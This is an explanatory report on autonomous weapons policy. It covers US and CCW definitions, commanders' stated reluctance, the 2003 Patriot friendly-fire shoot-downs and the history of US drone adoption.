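# Will armed forces build autonomous weapons? Military preferences and the advantage of training AI first

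## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where. Not all such weapons rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and some types have been in service for decades.

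Governments have discussed rules for these weapons for more than ten years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the member states gave their experts two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

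Apart from the legal argument, people disagree about whether armed forces will build autonomous weapons in large numbers. Some expect that they will not, because soldiers do not want weapons they cannot control. Critics of this view answer either that armed forces already want autonomy, or that whoever trains and fields military AI first gains an advantage that rivals cannot ignore. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different weapons in mind.

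### The American definitions

The United States issued official definitions in 2012 and revised them in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying the individual target or specific group of targets to attack, and engaging means attacking. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revision shortened the 2012 phrase "human operator" to "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

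A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the munition. The Department defined "specific target group" narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but enemy tanks in general do not, and neither does a particular model of tank.

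The Directive counts a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous even if a person supervises it. It calls such weapons operator-supervised, and their operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Public debate mostly uses looser terms. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, on the loop if a person watches and can stop an attack, and out of the loop if neither check exists. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* traces this scheme to a 2013 Human Rights Watch publication, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that the three phrases are not universally agreed legal classes. They are also vague enough that an official can say a human is in the loop and mean only that somebody launched the weapon. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous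 weapons whose views the Future of Life Institute reported, thinks the phrase may even hinder thinking about what is wrong with such systems.

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its glossary does not define "appropriate".

### Four weapons, sorted

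A warship's close-in defence gun is an autonomous weapon system when it is in automatic mode, because it detects an incoming missile and fires without anyone approving the shot. If the crew can halt it, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, with a human on the loop. The US Navy's version reacts faster than any human could and dates to the 1980s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon. The gun becomes semi-autonomous if it is set to wait for a crew member's approval. According to the Lieber Institute article, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds can likewise fall into any of these categories, depending on how its crew uses it.

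A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Some home in on radar signals. If a crew sends one out to attack any enemy radar that switches on, the crew has chosen only a class of targets, so the weapon is autonomous. If it also has no link back to the crew, nobody is on the loop either. But the Directive counts the same munition as a semi-autonomous "fire and forget" weapon if the crew knows where one particular radar is and launches so that the sensor is unlikely to detect any other.

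The pilot of a small attack drone may pick out a vehicle on the video feed and have software steer the drone onto it in the last stage of flight, without a radio link. The Directive lists this function, called terminal guidance, as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the vehicle, even though the pilot cannot call the drone back once the link is gone. This may surprise readers who think of control as the power to stop an attack.

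A drone that flies to a district and attacks any vehicle it finds is an autonomous weapon. Under the Directive, even a single model of tank does not count as a specific group, and "any vehicle" is a broader class. A live feed and an abort button would make the drone operator-supervised, but it would still be autonomous and would need a special high-level review. The ship's gun is exempt from that review because it defends a crewed vessel, under supervision, against objects rather than people.

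Real weapons can fall between the last two cases. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, relaying an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that software on board then chose the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The software only refined the point of aim if the operators had chosen the station as the target, but it selected the target if they had chosen only a place to look. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage alone which description is right, because that depends on what the operators had decided.

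The claim that militaries do not want autonomous weapons is plainly false for the ship's gun. It is also false for the radar-hunting munition, at least among the forces that have bought one. *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, then teaching at the US Military Academy, lists loitering munitions and surface-to-air missiles among existing weapons that can operate with no human in the loop. Demand for terminal guidance proves little either way, and a sceptic can even cite it as a sign that forces want a person to choose the target. The claim is worth taking seriously for the drone that searches for any vehicle and for similar weapons that go out to attack, choose targets within a broad class and operate where civilians may be.

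### Where other definitions draw the line

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap as the Pentagon pushes AI into weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines the term much as the US does. Other definitions are much narrower or broader. Jones (2020), in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign text, limits *lethal* autonomous weapons to those that target people, which excludes missile defence. DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* describes a Swiss proposal to cover any weapon that partly or fully replaces a human in the use of force, notably in targeting. At most one of the four weapons above counts under Jones's definition. Three count under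 the Directive if the radar-hunting munition is searching for a class of targets. Arguably all four count under the Swiss proposal.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS has been working towards common ground. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Whether to include "identify" had been one of the most debated issues at a session that autumn, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The wording matters because each function added to the list is another condition that a weapon must meet to count as autonomous. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the characterization. The group adopted its final report by consensus the following month, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

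Just before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, the group's chair put on record the understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization, and that a weapon's intended purpose or primary function does not matter. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, however, depends on what the weapon "is intended to" attack. Suppose a drone's software can search for targets by itself, but its owner means to use it only on targets that a pilot has marked. On a plain reading, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition but autonomous under the group's characterization. An armed force could therefore acquire many such drones while sincerely saying that it does not want autonomous weapons.

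### The unwillingness claim and the people who decide

The unwillingness claim is the claim that armed forces will not pursue autonomous weapons because they do not want them. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Commanders dislike weapons that they cannot control.
2. Their dislike shapes what the services ask for, a service being an army, navy, air force or similar branch with its own budget and careers.
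3. What the services ask for decides what gets built.

If all three hold, weapons like the searching drone should stay rare. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow.

Much of the first premise's appeal comes from combat experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opens his case for human judgment with a twenty-seven-hour firefight that his US Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. But the premise concerns control, and an autonomous weapon can still be predictable. The Directive requires that a weapon complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise break off or obtain further input. A commander who trusts those limits may no longer object. Jones would not trust them, because she holds that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. Unpredictability is the quality commanders most dislike, but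 Jones also holds that it is an advantage when one such weapon meets another.

The second premise is about institutional preference, meaning what an organisation tends to ask for, fund and promote people for. This can differ from what its members say they prefer. Officers may be uneasy about a weapon that their service funds generously, or like one that gets little funding.

For the United States in 2026, the third premise looks the weakest, because many people outside the armed services take part in the decision. Civilian leadership, meaning the ministers, officials and legislators who direct and fund the services, can refuse a weapon that a service wants. Under the Directive, two civilian under secretaries and a military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy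 Secretary of Defense, also a civilian, can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need.

Civilian leaders can also push for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In September 2026 he launched Project Agincourt, a programme to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project should lead by October 2027 to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities". The new command could ask for autonomous weapons even if the existing services do not. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that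 the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the work by early December.

Project Agincourt also distinguishes the combatant commanders, who run operations in a region such as the Pacific or Europe, from the services that normally equip them. It offers the commanders more freedom to choose systems, and it links robotics firms directly with military units, which gives suppliers influence over what the units want. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Pentagon's public rupture in 2026 with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, partly to the two sides' different terms for autonomous weapons.

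Congress has to approve both the new command and its money. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reported that, as of mid-October 2026, Congress had not yet passed a defence budget that would settle the nearly $55 billion the Pentagon planned for its autonomous warfare group. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contained dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI. The survey covered only ten of more than three hundred projects, some of them at an early stage, but work on a weapon can continue even when the officials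 involved see its dangers.

### Two answers, and where the views part

Some critics deny the first premise because they think armed forces do want autonomy. They can point to the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the document envisions moving from the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is roughly a move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. But the evidence is mixed. The same doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine's chapter on the future of targeting also falls well short of an order for weapons.

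The other answer rests on a training advantage, the gain claimed for whoever trains and fields military AI systems first, chiefly because data from use improve the systems and one machine's skill can be copied to all the others. On this view, a force that holds back would fall behind, even if its commanders dislike autonomous weapons. The April doctrine similarly says that adversaries' advances in AI and the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nasu and Korpela also argue that abstaining states would deprive themselves of a potentially decisive technology.

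The two answers need different evidence, and purchases alone cannot tell them apart. An order for ten thousand drones looks the same in a budget whether enthusiasm or fear of a rival put it there. The views part on four points:

- What soldiers and officers say. The unwillingness claim needs their dislike to be widespread, and to be a dislike of autonomy itself. If they object only to unreliable machines, better machines will remove the objection.
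- Whether an early lead in military AI lasts. If rivals can catch up quickly, a force can afford to wait, and the training advantage compels very little.
- Whether rivalry overrides reluctance. Even a lasting advantage changes nothing unless governments respond to it by fielding weapons that their commanders would rather not have.
- What governments have decided and bought. Large orders for drones with terminal guidance leave the unwillingness claim standing. Orders for weapons that search for their own targets within a broad class count against it.

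## The case that commanders do not want weapons they cannot control

Commanders answer for every strike their units make. Their plans depend on knowing what each weapon will do, for example when infantry must advance as soon as the artillery stops. They also dread hitting friendly troops. With a weapon that chooses its own targets, a commander must answer for a choice that no subordinate made, cannot tell the neighbouring unit exactly what the weapon will strike or when, and has to trust software to tell friend from enemy. This is the reasoning behind the first premise of the unwillingness claim.

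Commanders want their missions to succeed, says Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). She says they therefore want lethal effects at scale, but also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. If she is right, even a commander with no interest in the ethics of autonomous weapons has practical reasons to distrust an unpredictable one. She also thinks the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology.

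### What senior officers have said

General Paul Selva, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the best-known statement of this view at his nomination hearing on 18 July 2017 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva*, 2017). A senator asked him about Directive 3000.09, describing it as forbidding any machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the decision-making loop. Selva said he expected a "raucous debate" in the Pentagon and favoured keeping the restriction. He said that the laws of war demand proportionate and discriminate action, and that he did not think it reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He also warned against unleashing robots "that we do not know how to control", though he thought that danger was far in the future.

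Selva had said much the same in 2016, when he called removing humans from decisions to inflict violence "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross" (quoted in Scharre 2017, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*).

The full testimony is less clear-cut than its famous quotation. The senator had overstated the rule. The Directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so Selva was defending a stricter limit than the one in force. A minute earlier he had called AI's contribution to the speed and accuracy of command "very compelling". He declined to discuss particular autonomy projects in air defence, or in getting forces into defended areas, for fear of exposing them. He also wanted the United States to study autonomous weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses. These views are compatible, but they do not amount to rejecting the technology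 altogether.

Civilian officials of the same period were less firm. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in December 2016 that "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" would turn advances in AI into military advantage. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in his preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Work's phrase implies a continuing role for people without ruling out autonomy. Frank Kendall, who ran weapons acquisition, worried in August 2016 that other countries would be less constrained than the United States, putting it at a fundamental disadvantage. In his slides (2018), Scharre sets Kendall's remark beside Selva's, lists reasons for keeping humans in the loop, including law, ethics, safety and operational control, and asks whether enemies will have similar concerns.

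Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, gave the most recent prominent warning at a conference in Tampa on 19 May 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he called for a "reality check" and said that very few battlefield systems, if any, run true AI "at the edge", meaning on the weapon or device itself. He said that whoever decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict. He also said that machines "can't be held accountable", that no algorithm can predict every surprise of war, and that there will always be a human in the loop.

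Bradley raises two objections, one about confidence and one about accountability. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that he compared AI with the first stone thrown from a sling, whose thrower had to be confident that it would hit the intended target. Nobody can call back a thrown stone, so this standard requires predictable effects, not the power to intervene. A well-tested autonomous weapon could in principle meet it. Bradley seems to accept this, because the Associated Press reports that he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided humans have confidence in the result. His objection about accountability would remain however accurate the weapons became, because a court martial cannot try a machine.

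His remarks also went against the position of his superior, Hegseth, who wants AI adopted quickly and with few constraints. Asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the aim was to help troops identify targets faster so they could strike sooner. Officials in Bradley's command talked mostly about relieving troops of routine work, and its head of acquisition said AI was there to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it.

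Statements like these show that some senior US officers are reluctant to adopt autonomous weapons, and will say so when their civilian leaders are pushing for them. Surveys are needed to measure how common this reluctance is, and the statements cannot show how much of it comes from concern for careers and service identity.

### A mistake in the mountains

Ray Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, writes from much further down the chain of command. Twenty hours into the 2009 firefight in the Khowst mountains, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

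Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He grants that an AI system might have changed the outcome by fusing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to judge intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and software that matches pixels against learned patterns cannot weigh the context as a person does. Others, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, consider such gaps temporary, but Ramos replies that more data and computing power will not close them.

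The episode doesn't help his case on accuracy, because a trained human with good information and full control chose the wrong target. A supporter of autonomy could cite it too. It better supports the argument from responsibility, because everyone in the platoon knew who had made the decision, and Ramos could explain why he had made it.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has a much longer record. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on it for more than 35 years. Like the ship's gun, Patriot can wait for an operator to authorise each shot (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode).

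Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley and his colleagues found its software too "brittle" for this, meaning that it handled unusual situations unreliably, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

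US Patriot units made eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine intercepted ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's finding that Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The programmed criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although Iraq's alone would have been enough, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The battery sent an electronic identification query but received no answer, most likely because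 the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without its crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew then fired on the Tornado. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry put their decision time at about a minute, and Hawley's 2007 report put it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. They also could not see the wider air picture, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no link of its own to headquarters, not that a machine acted alone.) The crew decided to fire, but they relied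 on a machine's classification that they had little means of checking.

Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a US jet firing on a Patriot radar, which was apparently the same encounter.

After the Tornado, the Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. The arrangement failed in April, when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.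 The interceptor found no missile where the track had been. Its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. The Washington Post (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unjust, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The recommendation is the strongest evidence in the case for the argument from responsibility, because an officer faced punishment for a shot he had not meant to order. Other officers could reasonably conclude that they would bear the risk of automation.

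The response went well beyond one reprimand. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army board judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, wanted it to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not lengthen the training much. In a 2006 operational test of upgraded software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, according to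 Hawley's 2007 report.

Supporters of the first premise can point out that officers restricted Patriot's autonomy within days, in the middle of a war, even though doing so weakened missile defence. But they acted only after a fatal shoot-down. For the previous decade, the Army had encouraged crews to trust the system without question while reducing their training and experience. The restrictions also came from a different service, whose pilots had to fly past the batteries. The Army kept Patriot and continued to upgrade it. SpaceNews reports that, despite the accidents, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Hawley himself does not want to abolish automatic operation, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each shot.

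Hawley's account raises another difficulty for the claim that commanders do not want weapons they cannot control. For about twenty years, systems like Patriot had been subject to a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, officials would declare the requirement met if somebody was at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, commanders who sincerely dislike uncontrolled weapons may field one while believing they control it.

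### Commanders already delegate

Commanders already exercise control without choosing every target, so they might accept autonomous weapons even if they refuse weapons they cannot control.

Air defence units in the United States and allied countries work under a weapons control status, which a commander can tighten or loosen as the situation changes. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. A commander who sets weapons free accepts not knowing which aircraft the unit will attack, or when. The commander's control then consists of limits on the area, period and kind of target, and trust in whoever applies them.

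Even weapons hold, the strictest of the three standard settings, lets a crew decide to fire in self-defence, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. When the Air Force later withdrew that right as well, its rule became stricter than any of the three.

Armed forces delegate to machines as well as to the people who carry out these orders, even though a crew can notice that something looks odd, ask a question or refuse, and its members can stand trial afterwards. Scharre counted more than thirty nations with defensive weapons, such as Patriot and the ship-based Aegis, that have supervised automatic modes. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, needs no permission to attack once launched. Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey had bought it by 2017. Buyers can limit where they send it and what it looks for, and evidently they regard that as enough control.

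Accountability need not disappear either. If a commander answers for what happens under weapons free, the same commander could answer for what an autonomous weapon does within its set limits. Bradley's point that machines cannot be held accountable then shows that some human must be, but not that a human must be in the loop of every use of force, as he concludes. Holding the commander accountable is fair, however, only if the commander could roughly foresee what the weapon would do. An officer who remembers the tactical director's reprimand may not want to take responsibility for a weapon whose mistakes nobody can foresee.

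The premise therefore supports the narrower claim that commanders resist weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict, within limits they can set, well enough to be willing to answer for the results.

### Open sea and crowded streets

Those who argue that commanders do not want weapons they cannot control can reply that the precedents for delegation come from easy settings. Over open sea, a small object flying fast and straight at a warship is very probably a missile, and there is little nearby to confuse it with. A radar can be detected by its transmissions. Searching for people on land is quite different, because whether someone is a target can depend on intentions that no sensor measures. Ramos likewise thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but he objects to them in close combat on the ground.

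Patriot's history supports the reply. The control logic that suited Safeguard at the edge of space became unreliable when the Army used it at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, even though the logic had changed far less than the surroundings. A commander can therefore learn little from a good record in missile defence about how a weapon will behave in a town.

Air defence crews and systems make mistakes even over water. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines that case alongside the Patriot accidents and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. If such mistakes happen where aircraft follow published routes and carry equipment that identifies them, a drone that hunts people, who do neither, is likely to make more. But humans took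 part in those decisions too, so a person in the loop may not catch the error.

The reply defends the first premise for weapons like the searching drone, but not for missile defence or radar hunting. On land, much of the reluctance comes from doubts about reliability, but Selva's objection to letting robots decide whether to take a life would apply even to a reliable machine.

Governments may loosen human control over targeting before commanders' concerns are settled. British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries are debating similar changes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", which is an argument about rivals and does not address commanders' worry about control.

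## Service identity, careers and the slow adoption of uncrewed aircraft

Apart from any concern about ethics or control, a service may resist a weapon because it competes for money with the aircraft or ships the service values most, or because it does the job on which senior officers built their careers. Younger officers may doubt that specializing in it will get them promoted. An air force run by pilots could therefore be slow to ask for uncrewed aircraft, even if everyone in it trusted the technology. The claim that armed forces are unwilling to build autonomous weapons would then rest on an institutional preference, whatever individual officers felt about machines that kill.

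The American record with uncrewed aircraft is a long test of this idea. Few of these aircraft count as autonomous weapons, because people fly most of them by remote control, but they raise the same question of whether a service will let a machine take over a job that defines it. On V-J Day in 1945, General Henry Arnold of the US Army Air Forces said that aeroplanes "with no men in them at all" might fight the next war. Over the next seventy years, the United States developed such aircraft only in small steps, according to *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), a dissertation by an Air Force lieutenant colonel at the Naval Postgraduate School.

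### Three theories of military change

Political scientists disagree about what gets a reluctant service to change. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, argues that armed forces seldom change much on their own and that the pressure to change comes mainly from civilians. In his account, civilian leaders intervene when they see a growing threat, often by protecting a "maverick" officer whose ideas the rest of the service rejects. If Posen is right, armed forces should adopt drones when civilian leaders fear an enemy enough to overrule the generals.

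In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen studied major innovations, in which one of a service's main combat arms changes how it fights or the service creates a new arm. He saw these changes as ideological struggles within the service over how to win the next war. Senior officers win by using their control of promotions and appointments to open a career path for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* labels this a bottom-up theory, though the younger officers need senior patrons. If Rosen is right, drones should stay marginal until officers can rise to general by commanding them.

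In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States bought the particular uncrewed weapons it did. Munitions dominated the earlier arsenal, while remotely controlled aircraft have dominated the past three decades. According to the Hoover Institution, the book challenges explanations based on capacity or structure and traces the choices to beliefs and service identities. Coventry (2026), in a review of the same title, describes two of these beliefs. One is that technology advances in leaps and whoever moves first wins. The other is that the public will not tolerate casualties, which gives leaders a reason to take Americans off the battlefield. Both beliefs increase demand for uncrewed weapons, so on this theory military culture can speed adoption as well as slow it. Service identity then affects which uncrewed weapons a service accepts, and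 for which jobs.

### Who resisted, and who forced the change

Missiles threatened the role of pilots before drones did. Carl Builder, whose study of service cultures Grant cites, blamed pilot culture for the Air Force's initial lack of interest in intercontinental ballistic missiles in the 1950s, even as the Soviet threat grew.

Cruise missiles, in effect small pilotless jets that fly one way, met similar resistance in the 1970s. Air Force leaders wanted a new bomber, the B-1, but a long-range missile that old bombers could launch from a safe distance weakened the case for it. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and relied on the missile. His successor revived the bomber before the missile entered service in 1982, so the Air Force ended up with both. This episode fits Posen's theory well, because a civilian made a decision that the service would not have made.

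The Navy's experience with a small drone called the Pioneer fits the pattern less well. The Navy ordered seventy-two of them in January 1986, for $87.7 million, mainly to spot targets for its battleships' guns. Pioneers flew more than 300 sorties in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi soldiers learned to expect heavy shells after a Pioneer appeared, and one group surrendered to one. Yet the Navy left drones out of its 1994 plan for its future mix of aircraft, and it gave up the Pioneer in 2002 with no replacement ready.

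Grant sees that gap as a sign of a lack of cultural commitment, but the Pioneer also had serious faults. Ships had to catch it in a net, which could damage it on every flight. The early version had 363 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with a traditional limit of 15 to 25. Naval officers could have disliked it for these faults, even if they had no careers to protect.

Civilians intervened much more forcefully in the Air Force. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the service's civilian head and its top general. The main reason was that the service had mishandled nuclear weapons, but according to Grant, frustration over drones and fighter purchases also contributed. The Air Force then expanded its drone fleet, as Posen would predict.

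Two years later Gates directed nearly $50 million towards technology that would let one person control several drones at once. *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (Scharre, 2014) reports that this time the Air Force did not comply. Its officials informally called the technology a "decade after next" investment. Gates could make the service fly more drones of a kind it already had, but he could not make it develop a way to fly them with fewer pilots. Grant concludes from such cases that civilian leaders have less power over the services than they have in Posen's theory. The resistance may also have been partly reasonable. Gates wanted surveillance for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and his critics thought he was neglecting the longer term. The simple drones that the services bought in quantity work mostly in places where they are not under fire.

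Scharre, who had worked on autonomy policy in Gates's Pentagon, found clearer evidence of service identity by comparing two almost identical aircraft. Air Force officers flew the Predator from the United States, wearing flight suits and using a joystick in a mock cockpit. The Army's Gray Eagle took off and landed automatically, and enlisted soldiers directed it from a console. The Army was about to introduce a control station that let one soldier handle two aircraft, the kind of automation the Air Force resisted. But the Army insisted on sending its operators to the war zone, although an internal study in 2011 had confirmed that flying some missions from home would provide more surveillance at little cost. It also feared losing its drones to the Air Force if it operated them as the Air Force did.

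Both services had the same technology, so it cannot explain why each refused what the other accepted. Scharre's explanation is that flying defines an Air Force pilot and deploying to war defines a soldier. His comparison also bears on autonomy more directly than the rest of the drone record, because one person can control several aircraft only if the aircraft do more on their own. Some in the Air Force objected that such aircraft would be "out of control". Commanders raised the same objection in the previous section, but Air Force pilots also had jobs to lose, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the objection came from concern about control or about jobs.

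In July 2014 Scharre put uncrewed systems' share of American research, development and procurement spending at 5 percent. That figure is now out of date, and even then it was weak evidence of resistance. A service may spend little on drones because they cost less than fighters, or because the better ones are not ready.

### Usefulness, money and culture

Grant tried to separate these explanations. He used documents and interviews to study why the Air Force and Navy adopted some drones and rejected others, covering ten programmes between 1991 and 2015. The successful programmes addressed a military problem and had sufficiently mature technology and steady funding. Culture affected how firmly a service adopted a drone but did not determine the outcome by itself. Institutional factors such as budget priorities and personnel policies had the most influence in peacetime and in long wars, and a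 severe crisis could overcome them only for months.

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, met needs that commanders had at the time. The Air Force developed the X-45, a more advanced combat drone, when no compelling threat required it, and then rejected it. A purely cultural theory would not easily explain this difference, since the Air Force had the same pilots in both cases.

The Navy's attempt to put a combat drone on aircraft carriers is harder to classify. Its experimental X-47B landed on a carrier in 2013, but the Navy could not agree whether the planned successor should mainly carry out surveillance or strikes. Meanwhile, the carriers' reactors, catapults and elevators were wearing out and budgets were shrinking. Pilots also had reason to object, because the Navy grades carrier landings and an aircraft that lands itself takes away a source of status. A Navy captain told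 Grant that the service expected any armed drone to be foolproof and to keep a man in the loop. The strike drone never entered service. Much of its technology went into the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker that helps fighter pilots by refueling their aircraft instead of replacing them.

Grant's results support Rosen's view of careers but not his view of budgets. Drone units gained credibility once respected mid-level officers led them, and acceptance grew again when officers from the new career fields reached high rank. Rosen gave budgets little weight, but in Grant's cases, programmes that lost funding for more than a year had to scale back their goals.

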